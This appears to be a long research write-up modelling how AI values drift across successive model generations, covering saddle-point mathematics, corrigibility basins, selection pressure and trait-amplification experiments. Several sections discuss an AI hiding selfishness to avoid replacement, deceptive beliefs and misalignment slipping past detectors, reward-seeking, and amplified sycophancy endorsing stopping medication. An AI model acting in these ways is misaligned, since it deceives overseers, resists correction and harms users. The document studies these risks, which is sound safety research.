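A standard rule for training AI models produces flat growth. Suppose a model can respond to a situation with behaviour A or B. It chooses A with probability p, and A earns Δ more reward than B.

One possible law for the spread of A is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

dp/dt = r·p·(1 − p)

Here a rare behaviour grows in proportion to its frequency, and its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at the constant rate r. Going from one in a million to 1% raises the log-odds by 9.2, which takes about 35 steps at r = 0.262, the same as at an ordinary saddle.

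Plain softmax policy gradient works differently. The model has a score for each behaviour, θ_A and θ_B, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

The log-odds of A are then θ_A − θ_B. Training changes each score in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on the expected reward. The expected reward is p·Δ plus a constant. A small increase in θ_A changes p at a rate of p(1 − p), and a small increase in θ_B changes it at the opposite rate. With learning rate η, the log-odds therefore rise at the rate 2ηΔ·p(1 − p). To turn this into growth in p, one multiplies by p(1 − p) once more:

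dp/dt = 2ηΔ · p²(1 − p)²

For small p, the growth rate is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model rarely tries A, so training rarely reinforces it. The other arises because a given change in the score has little effect on a probability that is already tiny.

If 2ηΔ is 0.262, a behaviour takes about 3.8 million steps to go from one in a million to 1%. The first doubling, to two in a million, takes half of those steps. The last tenfold increase, from 0.1% to 1%, takes fewer than 3,500. Anyone who started observing when the behaviour was at 0.1% would see it spread quickly and might wrongly guess that it had appeared recently.

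Switching to the natural policy gradient, a small change in the training rule, restores the logarithmic law. It in effect divides each score's update by the probability of that behaviour. This cancels one factor of p, so the log-odds rise at the constant rate ηΔ, as in the replicator equation. With the same reward and learning rate as before, going from one in a million to 1% takes about 70 steps instead of 3.8 million. Two developers could therefore reward the same behaviour equally, yet one stay could last more than 50,000 times as long as the other.

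Noise in this setting differs from the additive noise of the previous subsection because a probability cannot fall below zero. When training uses sampled responses, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million usually does not appear in a batch, so it gets no direct reinforcement in most steps and a comparatively large update in a few.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes the other side of this effect in diffusion language models, which write text by gradually filling in masked words. Such a model can reach the same correct answer by several routes. Only the routes it samples receive direct updates, so a route it samples slightly more often early in training gets more reinforcement and becomes even more frequent. Ahmadi and colleagues call this trajectory locking. The blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar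 effect between two ways of doing a task that earn equal reward.

Neither equation describes a real language model exactly, because the two-score model treats each situation separately. In a neural network, training on one situation also changes behaviour in others, so a behaviour that is rare in one situation can grow because training reinforces it in others. The blog post *Physics of RL* adds this transfer to a toy model that resembles the replicator equation. In simulations, a reasoning pattern that started out less probable could still take over if the training environments were more diverse. The post warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic and proposes testing them on small models. Researchers have begun to measure how quickly traits spread in actual training runs, as in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

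### Delayed loss of stability

Developers revise their methods, so the multipliers may change while the lineage is near the fixed point. Suppose a fixed point begins as an attractor and slowly becomes unstable in one direction. The logarithm of the multiplier in that direction starts at −0.30 and rises by 0.02 each generation. It reaches zero at generation 15, after which the fixed point repels in that direction.

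The deviation is the product of all the multipliers so far, so its logarithm is their sum. After n generations the deviation has changed by a factor of

exp(0.01·n·(n − 31))

At generation 15 it is down to 9% of its initial size. It then starts to grow, but regains its initial size only at generation 31, when the multiplier is already 1.38 and still rising.

If the initial deviation is 0.005, just too small for the tests to detect, the tests first detect a deviation at generation 34. By then the fixed point has been unstable for 19 generations. The deviation passes the failure level of 0.1 at generation 39. That leaves 5 generations of warning, compared with 8 or 9 at a constant multiplier of 1.3, because here the multiplier keeps rising.

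A longer or stronger period of attraction lengthens this delay by making the deviation smaller. In such a case, the early part of the record reflects real stability, since the lineage would have recovered from a disturbance at generation 5. It would no longer recover at generation 25, even though the deviation is smaller by then.

Noise limits how small the deviation can become, which shortens the delay. In the example above, noise of 0.0001 makes little difference because the deviation never falls much below 0.0005. But if the logarithm of the multiplier rises ten times more slowly, by 0.002 per generation, stability is lost at generation 150. Without noise, a deviation of 0.005 would then shrink to less than a trillionth and become detectable only at generation 304. With noise of 0.0001, the tests would typically detect it around generation 203.

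*Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise* (Berglund and Gentz, 2000) proves a general result of this kind in continuous time. In a pitchfork bifurcation, an attractor becomes unstable and two new attractors emerge from it, one on each side. The simplest example is dx/dt = λx − x³, where λ slowly increases through zero. If λ rises at speed ε and there is no noise, the process stays near the old attractor for a time of order 1/ε after that attractor becomes unstable. Physicists have observed such delays in lasers and in a damped rotating pendulum.

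With noise of size σ, the process typically leaves within a time of order √(ln(1/σ)/ε). Changing the parameter ten times more slowly therefore lengthens the delay only about threefold. Berglund and Gentz conclude that noise eliminates the long delay unless it is exponentially small. Noise also determines which of the two new attractors the process goes to, with a probability close to one half for each.

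The delay depends only weakly on the amount of noise, σ. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, which compares theory with experiments, reports that the delay scales as √(ln(1/σ)). If σ is 10⁻⁴, for example, doubling the delay would require reducing σ to 10⁻¹⁶.

These calculations assume that the fixed point stays in place while its stability changes, but a change in training methods would probably move it too. If it moves a little each generation, the lineage falls behind by that amount each time, which keeps the deviation from becoming extremely small, much as noise does. Very long delays are therefore less likely in a real lineage than in the noiseless example.

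### Can a changing map make a saddle safe?

The earlier theorem that only a zero-volume set of starting values converges to a saddle assumed the same map at every step. If the map changes from one generation to the next, a lineage might converge to an unstable point. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) extends the theorem to a sequence of maps, one per step, under several conditions.

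All the maps must have the same fixed point. Their linear parts must also share one division of the space into directions in which distances may grow and directions in which they grow faster, by a factor above 1. Each map must be close enough to its linear part near the fixed point, and the faster growth must not die away too quickly. Under these conditions, a sequence of thin sheets replaces the single stable manifold, and a lineage that converges must jump from one sheet to the next at every step. Each sheet has zero volume, so all of them together do too. As with a single map, this result extends from the neighbourhood of the fixed point to the whole space only if the maps do not flatten whole regions onto sets of zero volume.

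The theorem sets no limit on the length of the stay. Suppose the multiplier at generation n is 1 + 0.3/n, so growth slows over time. This meets the condition on growth because the sum of 0.3/n is infinite, but a ten-thousandfold increase in the deviation would take about 15 trillion generations. If the multiplier were 1 + 0.3/n², the deviation would never grow by more than 57% in total.

The condition that all maps share the same growing directions is essential. Muşat and Boumal give a counterexample with two linear maps, each of which has an unstable fixed point at zero:

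g₁ takes (x, y) to (0, −x/5 + 2y)
g₂ takes (x, y) to (198x + y/5, 2y)

Applying g₂ twice and then g₁ takes (x, y) to (0, −7840.8x), and repeating these three steps takes every starting point to exactly zero. Each map alone would drive almost all lineages away, but in this order they bring every lineage back after six steps. The effect does not depend on the exact numbers. If −x/5 in g₁ becomes −0.21x, the lineage still converges, with a multiplier of −0.4 for every three steps.

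Conversely, two maps that are each stable can be unstable when alternated. Suppose one map takes (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and another takes it to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Zero is an attractor for each map, with both multipliers equal to 0.5. But if the two alternate, deviations in one direction grow about 4.5-fold with every pair of steps. If developers alternate between two training methods, testing each for stability separately does not show that the combination is stable.

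The theorem also requires the sequence of maps to be fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover developers who adjust their methods in response to test results, because their choice of map depends on the lineage's current values. If their corrections push the growing deviation back towards zero, the result is in effect a different map, which may have an attractor where the uncorrected one has a saddle.

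### Chains of saddles

After leaving one saddle, a lineage may pass near another. The delays can then multiply, because a trait that grows near the second saddle may have been shrinking throughout the stay near the first.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a function with such a chain in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. Near the first saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies one coordinate, x₁, by 1 + 2ηγ and another, x₂, by 1 − 2ηL. Here η is the step size, γ measures how steeply the function curves downward, and L, which is larger than γ, measures how steeply it curves upward. Once x₁ has grown enough, the process moves to a second saddle, where x₂ grows instead. But x₂ shrank near the first saddle, so it must first grow back. Getting past both saddles takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as getting past the first.

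In the made-up lineage, a trait that is halved for one generation needs ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.64, generations of 30% growth to recover. Suppose the lineage passes three saddles, and at each one a different trait grows by 30% per generation while the traits that have yet to grow are halved each generation. If those traits start at 0.1 and the first stay lasts 44 generations, the second lasts about 116 and the third about 423. The multipliers stay the same throughout, so a stay ten times longer than the first does not mean the lineage has become ten times more stable.

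Du and colleagues arrange d saddles in a chain in d dimensions, and the total time plain gradient descent takes to pass them grows exponentially with d. This slowdown occurs from ordinary random starts, such as a uniform draw from a cube, and for functions whose derivatives are reasonably well behaved. With occasional small random pushes, gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps in d, because every push restores a minimum deviation in the next unstable direction. In their simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the time plain gradient descent spent at each saddle grew by a roughly constant factor from one saddle to the next, while the version with random pushes spent about the same time at each.

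Random pushes shorten the stay only if they act along the unstable direction. Du and colleagues expect that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, whose randomness comes from sampling the training data, can still take exponential time in the worst case if some directions receive no noise. For a lineage of AI systems, the total transmission noise is therefore not enough to predict the length of the stay. If transmission adds no noise to a trait, its deviation can remain very small even when the noise in other traits is large.

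Gradient descent can take exponentially long to escape even in two dimensions. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) constructs a function where this happens from a fairly natural random start. A simpler case from Du and colleagues shows how it can happen with a single saddle. The process first comes down a long slope, where one coordinate halves at every step. At the saddle, the same coordinate grows by 50% per step, so each step on the slope adds about 1.7 steps to the stay. The random starts have to be extremely far from the saddle to make the delay exponential, so Du and colleagues regard this case as unnatural.

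Noise in every direction stops the delays from multiplying without limit. If the made-up chain has noise of 0.0001, each waiting trait stops shrinking at around that size, and the stays shorten from 44, 116 and 423 generations to about 25 each.

Stays can even become shorter along a chain of saddles. *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem* (Almada, 2014) surveys results for planar saddles in which the exit from one sets the starting distance at the next. If deviations shrink more slowly than they grow, the process leaves the first saddle at a distance from the next stable manifold that is much larger than the noise. For example, if the shrinking rate is half the growth rate and the noise is ε, the second stay starts at a distance of order √ε and lasts about half as long as the first. A third would last about a quarter as long as the first. At noise of 0.0001 and a growth rate of 0.262,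 the three stays would take about 35, 18 and 9 generations to reach a deviation of order 1.

In such a chain, chance also has less influence after the first saddle. A process that starts on the stable manifold is equally likely to leave the first saddle on either side. At the second saddle, it starts at a distance from the stable manifold that is much larger than the noise. The side from which it originally approached the first saddle therefore almost entirely determines the side on which it leaves the second.

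## Why might AI values have an unstable direction?

So far the multiplier of 1.3 has been an assumption. Researchers disagree about whether the values of real AI lineages would have any direction with a multiplier above 1, and most of their arguments are informal. Some arguments imply that a nearly aligned lineage would repair its remaining flaws, while others imply that certain flaws would grow or that flaws would persist.

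### The case for an attractor

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. A corrigible AI lets its overseers inspect it, tells them about its mistakes and does not resist when they change it. Christiano considers an AI that tries to do what its overseers want but may be wrong about much of what that is. Overseers nearly always want to be able to find and fix their AI's mistakes, and this wish is easy to recognise, so even an AI that poorly understands their other wishes would help them do it. When such an AI modifies itself or helps to build a successor, it favours a version that is easier to correct, because its overseers would prefer that version. Small errors then shrink over time, so developers don't need to specify human values exactly at the start.

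Roger Dearnaley argues more broadly in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* that any sufficiently capable AI that is close enough to alignment will move closer, even if nobody designed it to. Such an AI would recognise that its knowledge and computing power are finite, so its judgements may be wrong, including those about what to aim for. To judge its aims, it needs a standard other than the aims themselves, and Dearnaley proposes the purpose for which it exists. On his account, living things get their purposes from evolution, and the things they build inherit a purpose from the builder. A spider's web is for catching the spider's prey, so a hole in it should be repaired. An AI's purpose is whatever its designers intended, or should have intended if they made mistakes. A nearly aligned AI that accepts this would see its remaining misalignment as a defect. It would study what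 humans value, adjust its goals to fit, and help its developers do the same.

The argument also applies to a lineage of AIs. An AI built by another AI can trace its purpose back through its designers to the humans who started the chain, and each designer has a reason to limit copying errors.

Dearnaley lists three conditions. First, the AI must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing after many changes, even though its current goals always give it a reason to keep them. Second, the changes must aim at what humans want, which requires the AI to care about that. Third, the changes must make net progress without carrying the AI out of the basin, which he considers a hard research project.

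Most of the doubt concerns the condition about caring. An AI could agree that it has a purpose in Dearnaley's sense but not care about fulfilling it. He accepts that this step works only if the AI is already roughly aligned. He also warns that a model trained on human text will tend to think like a human, and so may treat self-interest as appropriate for itself.

Both arguments imply that if a nearly aligned model with a small flaw helps to train its successor, the successor's flaw should be weaker, which means a multiplier below 1. In Dearnaley's version, this should hold only for models capable enough to follow the reasoning. Neither argument implies that flaws will shrink in a lineage that starts outside the basin.

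### Is the basin wide in every direction?

In an online discussion of Christiano's argument, Abram Demski guessed that the basin is broad if developers are careful, but thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. He imagined an AI that works out values roughly as humans do and checks its reasoning against its current best idea of what counts as a mistake. If it starts close enough to human reasoning, it may remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful, because almost nobody works on the philosophical questions involved. Without such care, he thought, a good outcome would depend on the basin happening to be thick along all dimensions. If deviations grew along even one dimension, the fixed point would be a saddle.

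Wei Dai's main objection is that the overseers have flaws too. The overseers and their corrigible AI together form an agent whose aims may be a distorted version of what the overseers really value. In Christiano's argument, the AI corrects itself toward the overseers' wishes, but nothing corrects the wishes themselves. For the combined system to reach good values, human values would need their own basin of attraction. If they had one, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also recover from initial errors, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

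This objection is powerful because it holds even if every step of Christiano's argument is correct. A participant in the discussion defended corrigibility by arguing that it at least avoids locking in a first guess at the right values. Wei Dai replied that overseers with bad ideas about how to revise their values could also lock in errors.

Another participant pointed out that AI systems would influence the society in which later overseers grow up, so x(n) should include the overseers' values as well as the AI's. A series of steps that each look reasonable to people at the time could lead to any of several stable outcomes, including some that people today would reject with good reason. If so, a test that scores each model by its current overseers' approval could give a multiplier below 1 even while the distance from the original values stays the same or grows.

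Willingness to accept correction is a likely candidate for a thin dimension, because repairing every other flaw depends on it. If an AI becomes slightly less willing, that change is itself slower to repair. The change would still shrink if nothing else were acting on it, but if anything steadily favours resistance, it could grow instead.

### A saddle between service and self-interest

A reader of Dearnaley's earlier work suggested that the basins of bad attractors might lie next to the basin of alignment, with dangerous saddle regions between them. The reader gave the example of a model that is partly aligned and partly selfish but wise enough to hide its selfishness.

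Dearnaley asked why a slightly selfish AI would want to become more selfish, since it would need some ideal of greater selfishness to aim at. He said that evolution would supply one, but that AIs do not reproduce with random mutations and unequal survival unless someone deliberately arranges it. The reader guessed that a partly selfish AI would be more likely to entrench its selfishness than to reduce it, and that it would hide its wishes if it expected its developers to replace it once they knew them.

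Dearnaley then agreed in part. He thought an AI that had picked up enough selfishness from humans might reject his argument and rebel, but a slightly selfish one would accept it and repair the flaw. He accepted that the spectrum between serving one's creators and serving oneself has a saddle point, and placed it on the border of the basin of alignment. So he and the reader disagree mainly about how much selfishness it takes to reach that border.

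A made-up rule shows why this is hard to settle by measurement. Let s be the AI's degree of self-interest, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

s(n+1) = s + 1.25 · s · (1 − s) · (s − 0.4)

The fixed points are 0, 0.4 and 1, with multipliers 0.5, 1.3 and 0.25. If all other traits have multipliers below 1, the point at 0.4 is a saddle. A lineage that starts at 0.39 ends at 0, and one that starts at 0.41 ends at 1. An experimenter who worked only with models near 0 would measure a multiplier of 0.5, which doesn't show where the border is. Finding the border would require giving models different degrees of self-interest and seeing at what level self-interest begins to increase.

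### Which drives survive succession?

Garrett Baker describes a less orderly process in *Value drift threat models*. He imagines an advanced AI with a thousand separate drives, including real care for humans. It builds a successor with a somewhat different set of drives, which builds another, and so on. After many successions, Baker expects the remaining drives to include power-seeking, tool-building and intelligence enhancement, because they are useful in almost any environment. Care for humans probably would not survive, because each successor would have a slightly different idea of what such care means, and once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it would correct these changes.

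This argument does not yet establish an unstable direction for care. If each successor's idea of care differs at random from its predecessor's and nothing corrects the differences, the multiplier is 1 and the errors accumulate as a random walk. With random errors of size s, the typical deviation after n generations is s·√n. Errors of 0.01 would take about 100 generations to reach the failure level of 0.1, and errors of 0.0001 would take about a million. Drives that the environment rewards, by contrast, would grow from small beginnings.

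Baker also suspects that a few drives have much more influence than the rest, perhaps following a power law, and that they would determine most of what goes into the successor. This could produce real growth in the gaps between drives. Suppose, for example, that a successor inherits each drive in proportion to its influence raised to the power 1.3. If one drive has R times the influence of another, it has R^1.3 times as much in the next generation, so the logarithm of the ratio grows by 30%. A drive with a 10% lead would have 3.7 times the other's influence after ten generations. The same process would protect care for humans if care were among the strongest drives at the start.

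The drives active when an AI designs a successor may also differ from those active in its ordinary work. Baker compares this to people who care about fun but leave it out when they write moral philosophy. If so, tests of ordinary behaviour would measure the wrong drives.

One reader replied that a rapid and lasting change in environment is enough to cause drift, even without successors, until AIs are smart enough to anticipate the effect. Another thought that only an AI's most central goal was likely to stay stable, and that even this was not guaranteed. Baker noted that his examples might not be the ones that matter.

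### Drift that escapes detection

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, the idea that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests. In their scenario, an AI called Agent-0 has a long-term memory that gradually changes its values. Developers correct the changes they can see, and later use lie detectors to find hidden ones. Agents that drift undetectably remain, so hidden misalignment accumulates.

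Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current models, though it might be true of more powerful ones. They point out that the hypothesis relies on alignment being a very specific state that random changes would tend to destroy, but that misalignment that passes every test is also a very specific state. Drift would favour such misalignment only if there were many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and nobody had tested whether this is so. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without any attempt to make it honest or harmless, looked mostly benign.

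In one simulation, 10,000 agents drift at different rates while selection removes those that are detected. Fast drifters disappear first, so the remaining population drifts more and more slowly. The aligned share falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it falls as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. At a saddle, by contrast, the deviation grows by larger and larger amounts.

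Another simulation, with only four parameters, models gradient descent against a misalignment detector. Each time the detector flags a problem, training makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector slightly less reliable. Over many corrections, the detector increasingly overstates alignment, so misalignment can grow. The model stays aligned if distorting the detector also damages the model's abilities, which raises its loss. The version in which alignment fails predicts a multiplier below 1 on tests used in training and above 1 on held-out tests.

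A commenter thought that damage to a model's alignment training would mostly push it back toward the behaviour of its base model, the version that only predicts text. This might make the model incoherent but would be unlikely to give it harmful goals. The deviation would then approach a limit set by the base model instead of growing indefinitely. The commenter also held that misalignment caused by rewarding task completion should not count as drift, because the training selects for it.

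### Growth by selection

In replying to his reader, Dearnaley assumed that AIs do not undergo anything like natural selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives reasons to think that they already do. A training loop can run many instances of a model, keep those whose actions earn reward and drop the rest. After deployment, customers give new jobs to the instance that completed the last one. In a sandbox, an automatic scorer may check only whether the task got done, so it rewards completion even when people would have wanted the AI to refuse.

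Selection can spread a trait that nobody wants and that the AI does not aim for. According to the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, selection changes a trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. If each answer either has the trait or lacks it, selection multiplies the share of answers with the trait by the average weight that training gives those answers, divided by the average weight of all answers.

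*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models during reinforcement learning. The reward depended on answer quality, and the experimenters varied how closely an unrelated trait correlated with quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

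Such growth can be fast but brief. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and training gives good answers twice the weight of poor ones, so the average weight is 1.5. A rare quirk has no effect on reward, but 95% of the answers that contain it happen to be good. Their average weight is 1.95, so the quirk has a multiplier of 1.95/1.5, or 1.3. As good answers take over, the average weight approaches 2 and the quirk loses its advantage. Its frequency can rise only 1.9-fold in total (95% divided by 50%). To keep growing at the initial rate, it would have to stay correlated with success on new tasks that most other answers fail.

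*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies the same idea to alignment tests. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on the test score. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but raises the score. When score and true value are unrelated, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive, but after selection they make up about 35% of the beliefs that models hold. Deceptive beliefs have no advantage over good beliefs that score equally well. Both kinds spread by replacing beliefs that score badly, and they also stop spreading once those beliefs are gone. Better evaluators reduced deception but lowered test scores. Only a combination of better evaluators, regularly updated tests and random mutation reduced deception and raised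 true value without lowering scores. These are simulations of abstract beliefs, so they show what selection could do but don't measure how strong it is in practice.

### Reward-seeking

A trait that helps on nearly every task could keep growing for longer. The main example is reward-seeking, in which an AI habitually thinks about how to get reward and acts on those thoughts. *Physics of RL*, the toy model from the previous section, tracks three quantities in each training environment: how often the AI reasons about reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs when it does not. The AI gets better at each approach by using it, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

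In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better at the start and the ordinary approach doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves much faster. Otherwise the ordinary approach catches up, and from then on training favours neither. More diverse training helps reward-seeking only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs, roughly following a power law. Simulations in which some pairs of environments were more similar than others gave the same pattern.

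A commenter objected that the model ignores how hard skills are to learn. A single general skill might be easier to learn than many local ones, which would favour reward-seeking even more. But if reward-seeking always depends on local skill in each environment, it adds to what must be learned and brings little benefit. Reward-seeking also need not lead to harm, since an AI that acts as a good grader would want might behave well in new situations.

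Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, in December 2026. It splits the change in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning into the pressures that cause it. They checked the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

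The evidence from existing models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3 that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as their users, wanted something else. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

For a lineage, these models predict a multiplier above 1 while the tasks are still hard and near 1 once the AI has mastered them. Harder tasks in the next generation could restart the growth in reward-seeking. But if each generation began from a fresh base model and inherited nothing from the last, its reward-seeking would start from the same low level.

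### Pull against push

If correction shrinks a deviation while selection enlarges it, their relative strength decides the outcome. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, derives a condition for a population of AI agents. Let k be the population's average goal, k\* the intended goal and γ the strength of correction. V measures how much goals vary between agents, and g how strongly the environment rewards a change in goals. Then

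dk/dt = −γ·(k − k\*) + V·g

The population comes to rest where the two terms cancel, at a distance of |V·g|/γ from the intended goal. This resting point is stable only if γ is larger than the fastest rate at which the push V·g grows as the goal moves away. A constant push, however large, moves the resting point but cannot make it unstable.

A version with one number makes the difference clearer. Let y be the distance from the intended values. In each generation selection adds b + 0.3y, and correction removes c·y:

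y(n+1) = (1.3 − c)·y + b

With no correction, the multiplier is 1.3, as in the made-up lineage. With a correction of c = 0.8, it is 0.5, and for b = 0.01 the lineage settles at 0.02. With c = 0.35 and the same b, the multiplier is 0.95, and the lineage is still stable but settles at 0.2, beyond the failure level of 0.1. A measured multiplier below 1 therefore does not show that the values end up close to the intended ones. Much of the correction today comes from human developers, so the multiplier could change if they stopped.

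With several traits, a deviation can grow at first even when every multiplier is below 1. The previous section's map, (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so the deviation more than doubles in one generation before fading later. A researcher who measured only one generation could mistake this early growth for an unstable direction.

Qian tried to test the formula for the resting distance on groups of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. In all 72 runs the agents' goals became nearly identical, so V was close to zero and selection had almost nothing to act on. Qian concluded that the formula has not yet been shown to apply to real models. In an exploratory, unplanned observation near the boundary between two outcomes, lowering the reward for deviating brought every run to full alignment, while stronger correction changed nothing.

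### Values that neither grow nor fade

Values may also persist because they are difficult to change. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes several ways the behaviour of today's models could carry over to much more powerful ones. New models learn from text that older models wrote and from what people write about those models online. Companies hesitate to rewrite a behavioural specification that was agreed on by many teams and tested in billions of conversations. Users get used to how a model behaves, and other companies build software that relies on it, for example by assuming that the model will refuse harmful requests. The public may also object if a familiar standard, such as political impartiality, disappears.

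These forces can produce different multipliers. If a successor copies its predecessor's behaviour, errors included, the multiplier is near 1. If developers train every generation to fit the same old document, deviations from that document shrink, and the multiplier is below 1 even if the document no longer suits the models. Forethought thinks this could happen during very rapid AI progress, when developers under pressure might keep the existing specification as a safe default. OpenAI, by contrast, says it writes its specification for models up to three months ahead.

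Forethought expects developers to be able to train away narrow, easily noticed behaviours, but to find abstract attitudes and goals harder to change. The multiplier would then be well below 1 for narrow behaviours and closer to 1 for abstract attitudes and goals. Even some specific behaviours are hard to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test could pass from a teacher model to its student even when the training data was filtered.

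When the multiplier is close to 1, it is hard to tell whether deviations are shrinking or growing. Over 10 generations, a multiplier of 0.98 reduces a deviation to 82% of its initial size, while 1.02 raises it to 122%, and noise could easily hide that difference. Over 100 generations, 0.98 reduces the deviation to 13% of its initial size and 1.02 increases it about sevenfold. With a multiplier of 1.02, the made-up lineage would take 582 generations to fail, instead of 44.

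## Do small traits grow or fade when models train their successors?

Researchers have begun to measure how traits pass from model to model, at least for small models and simple traits. They give a model a trait, let it help train a successor, score the successor for the same trait, and repeat. Traits mostly persist or fade when each model only imitates its predecessor's text, but they grow reliably when each model learns to prefer its predecessor's answers to an older model's.

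Growth alone would not demonstrate a saddle, because it could also come from a repelling point or from chance.

### Learning from a predecessor's text

Roe and colleagues ran such loops with seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment (reckless financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, a belief in luck, pessimism about the company NVIDIA, and a mystical, effusive tone called bliss. They first trained an initial model on a small set of examples that show the trait. This seed model then answered requests for everyday advice, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on its answers. That copy wrote the training data for the next fresh copy, and so on. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100. Each round counts as a generation, though a very simple one, since a model passes only text to its successor.

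In most runs the trait stayed about as strong as in the seed model, or faded. It lasted better when the loop used more data. In the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers. In one set of runs it persisted for 20 generations without growing. When a trait this strong stays flat, the multiplier must be close to 1. For example, if a score of 50 changes by less than 10 points in 20 generations and the fixed point is near zero, the multiplier is between about 0.99 and 1.01.

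The results are less informative about weak traits. Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification only if the score rises at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth generation or later, a threshold they chose to exceed the scoring noise. A one-point rise would have to grow 15-fold to count, which requires a multiplier of about 1.145 over 20 generations or 1.57 over six. With the made-up lineage's multiplier of 1.3, it would take 11 generations. A short run without amplification therefore does not rule out a multiplier well above 1 for a trait that starts small.

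Roe and colleagues also ran the loop with free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate AI-written web text that ends up in later training data. These trials covered three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 trials, about 4%, amplified the trait.

The amplification that did occur depended on the exact amount of data. The belief in luck grew in Qwen3-4B when the seed set had 24 examples and each generation learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the belief fell to nearly zero by the sixth generation. In the document loop, a 32-billion-parameter model amplified misalignment and bliss with 30 documents per generation but not with 50.

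### Amplification or chance?

The luck experiment is evidence against a boundary between two basins at some level of the trait, which would also make the outcome depend sharply on the starting point. With such a boundary, extra seed examples should push a lineage toward more of the trait, but in the experiment they pushed it toward less.

Chance can explain part of this, because 30 examples give a successor only a rough estimate of how often its predecessor shows a trait. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers show the trait and that each successor exactly copies the share in its training data. With 30 examples per generation, sampling alone would typically change the share by 9 percentage points in one generation and by about 21 points over six. With 1,000 examples, the typical change over six generations would be about 4 points. A 15-point rise in a loop with 30 examples could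 therefore happen by chance, without a multiplier above 1.

Roe and colleagues reran selected settings with new random numbers to test how repeatable the amplification was. When they kept the seed model and changed only what came after it, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait. None of the 20 reruns for luck did. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 reruns did.

The figure for retrained seed models is weaker evidence against growth than it looks. Roe and colleagues chose seed set sizes where one or two examples make a large difference. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the seed model from 5% to 40% of the scale, and two more moved it past 80%. Many retrained seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so the loop had nothing to amplify.

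Hopelessness is the best candidate for real growth in these loops, and it accounts for 36 of the 43 successful reruns. In the standard loop, 20 of 30 reruns from an unchanged seed model amplified it. In the original experiments, some settings reached scores between 83 and 99 while neighbouring settings fell back to the initial model's level. A lineage close to a boundary between growth and decline would behave like this, because noise could push it either way. But nobody has mapped which starting scores lead to growth and which to decline, and the pattern across settings was irregular.

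Amplification also usually damaged the models' writing. The model that believed in luck ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies or echoed the question. Developers would probably notice such side effects even if they never tested for the trait. Amplified sycophancy was more worrying because the models remained fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

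### Preferring the latest model to an older one

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues tested a continual version in which each generation starts from its predecessor's weights. The preferred answers come from the predecessor and the rejected ones from the initial model. The researchers intended this as a simplified picture of a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the latest version.

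In Qwen3-4B, the belief in luck grew in every run that used at least 80 pairs per generation, and in some runs it became extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Most of these models stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When each generation started from the initial model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

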